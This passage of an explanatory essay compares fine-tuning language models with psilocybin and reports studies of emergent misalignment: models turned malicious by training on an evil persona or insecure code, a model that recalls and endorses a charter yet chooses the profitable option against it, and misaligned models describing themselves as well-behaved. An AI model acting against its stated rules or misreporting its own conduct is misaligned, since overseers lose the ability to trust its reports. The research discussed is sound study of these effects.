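The reverse experiment changes a model's dispositions and checks its knowledge. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on answers written in the voice of an evil character. The models became malicious on unrelated questions, but their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, hardly changed. Models trained on incorrect advice scored lower on the exam but showed almost no malice. The results form a double dissociation, but only between malice and general knowledge.

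Graham and colleagues similarly found that their political models scored within one percentage point of the original model on a test of school mathematics. A model trained on false claims about food safety scored 16 points lower than the original and became much more likely to endorse delusions. A model can therefore lose knowledge and change its conduct together, but the political training, which contained no falsehoods, changed attitudes without this loss.

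Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested a model's knowledge of the rules it was supposed to follow, which is closer to knowledge of what people value than knowledge of exam subjects is. They trained a model on a large set of documents about fictional dispatchers who choose ships for trade routes according to a charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

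For another copy, the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 decisions to favour profit over the charter, and this copy followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. It recalled the charter's clauses about as well as the first copy did, endorsed them about as often, and still stated a preference for following rules over making a profit. Another model, trained differently, sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning but then chose the more profitable ship.

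This is the clearest case of a model keeping its knowledge after a change in what it acts on, which the fourth step of the argument implies should not happen. However, the 164 decisions may have taught the model a habit specific to choosing ships, and an invented charter is much simpler than human values. The mismatch also differs from the one in the King's College London trial, because the model's choices changed without a change in its stated preferences, whereas the trial's volunteers reported more change than the before-and-after tests found.

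Recognising harm is another kind of moral knowledge. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, showed fine-tuned models one of their own answers beside a substitute and asked which they would be more likely to give. A model trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97 per cent of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14 per cent of the time when it was harmful. A model trained on risky financial advice did the reverse, picking 99 per cent of its harmful answers and few of its harmless ones. Both patterns require some ability to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, which neither model seems to have lost. When the models scored answers for harm directly, they rated harmful ones too low and harmless ones too high. Their moral judgement might be distorted, but noisy ratings would produce the same pattern.

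### Training compared with a drug

The table compares a dose of psilocybin with a fine-tuning run.

| | Psilocybin | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Receptor activity across much of the brain for a few hours, then whatever persists | The model's weights, until someone trains it again |
| Who chooses the direction | Nobody directly; it seems to depend on the person and the surroundings | The researcher, within the trained domain; effects elsewhere can be surprising |
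| Testing knowledge separately | Possible, but rarely done | Routine, with exams and quizzes |
| Repeating from an identical start | Impossible | Easy, by copying the original weights |

The last row shows the greatest advantage of the model experiments, which is that researchers can copy a model and train the copies differently. Baines and colleagues could attribute the fall from 90 to 13 per cent to the altered examples because the two copies were otherwise trained the same way. A trial can't give the same person both psilocybin and placebo as a first dose. Even with identical copies, the random order of training examples can affect the outcome. In three of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, misalignment appeared in one training run but not the other.

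Fine-tuning is in one respect a poor stand-in for a drug, because training examples contain opinions and psilocybin does not. The examples are more like the lectures at an ayahuasca centre than the ayahuasca itself. Directly altering a model's internal activity is a closer equivalent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of activity patterns associated with misalignment. Adding them to an untouched model made it broadly misaligned, and adding them more strongly had larger effects. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and the answers became more coherent. This intervention affects far less besides its target than psilocybin does, although the patterns partly overlapped with those of the normal assistant. The researchers got the same result after correcting for the overlap.

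### Attitudes and roles

A model's stated attitude may belong to a character it is imitating. Weckauff and colleagues discuss the idea that models learn from human writing to imitate many kinds of character, and that later training selects one of them. A malicious programmer would write insecure code, so training on it makes malicious characters more likely to appear elsewhere. This would explain why the educational framing matters, since a teacher might write the same code for good reasons.

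Some evidence suggests that models can take on such roles without much training. Graham and colleagues compared models trained to claim consciousness with the original model given five example answers in its prompt. The trained models expressed the associated preferences 31.5 per cent of the time on average, and the prompted model 27.4 per cent. Prompting changes no weights, so the original model must already have been able to express most of those preferences. But prompting reproduced little of the broader political shift and none of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, so training does more than select a role that a few examples could bring out.

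Models' descriptions of themselves don't always match their behaviour. In the study by Weckauff and colleagues, models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice often gave harmful answers, but when asked which description fitted them, they always chose that of a well-behaved AI system. Preliminary measurements suggested that the models represent harmful behaviour and self-description almost independently. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found closer agreement in versions of GPT-4.1, which rated themselves as more harmful when they became so. After corrective training, however, the smaller versions' self-ratings improved more than their behaviour did.

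People play roles too, including the role of someone changed by psilocybin. One way to test whether an attitude goes beyond words is to see whether it still guides choices when acting on it means giving something up. Baines and colleagues tested their models this way by raising the price of the ship that the charter required. As the price rose, the copy trained only on decisions where the charter and profit favored the same choice kept choosing that ship, while the copy trained with the 164 altered decisions chose it less and less often.
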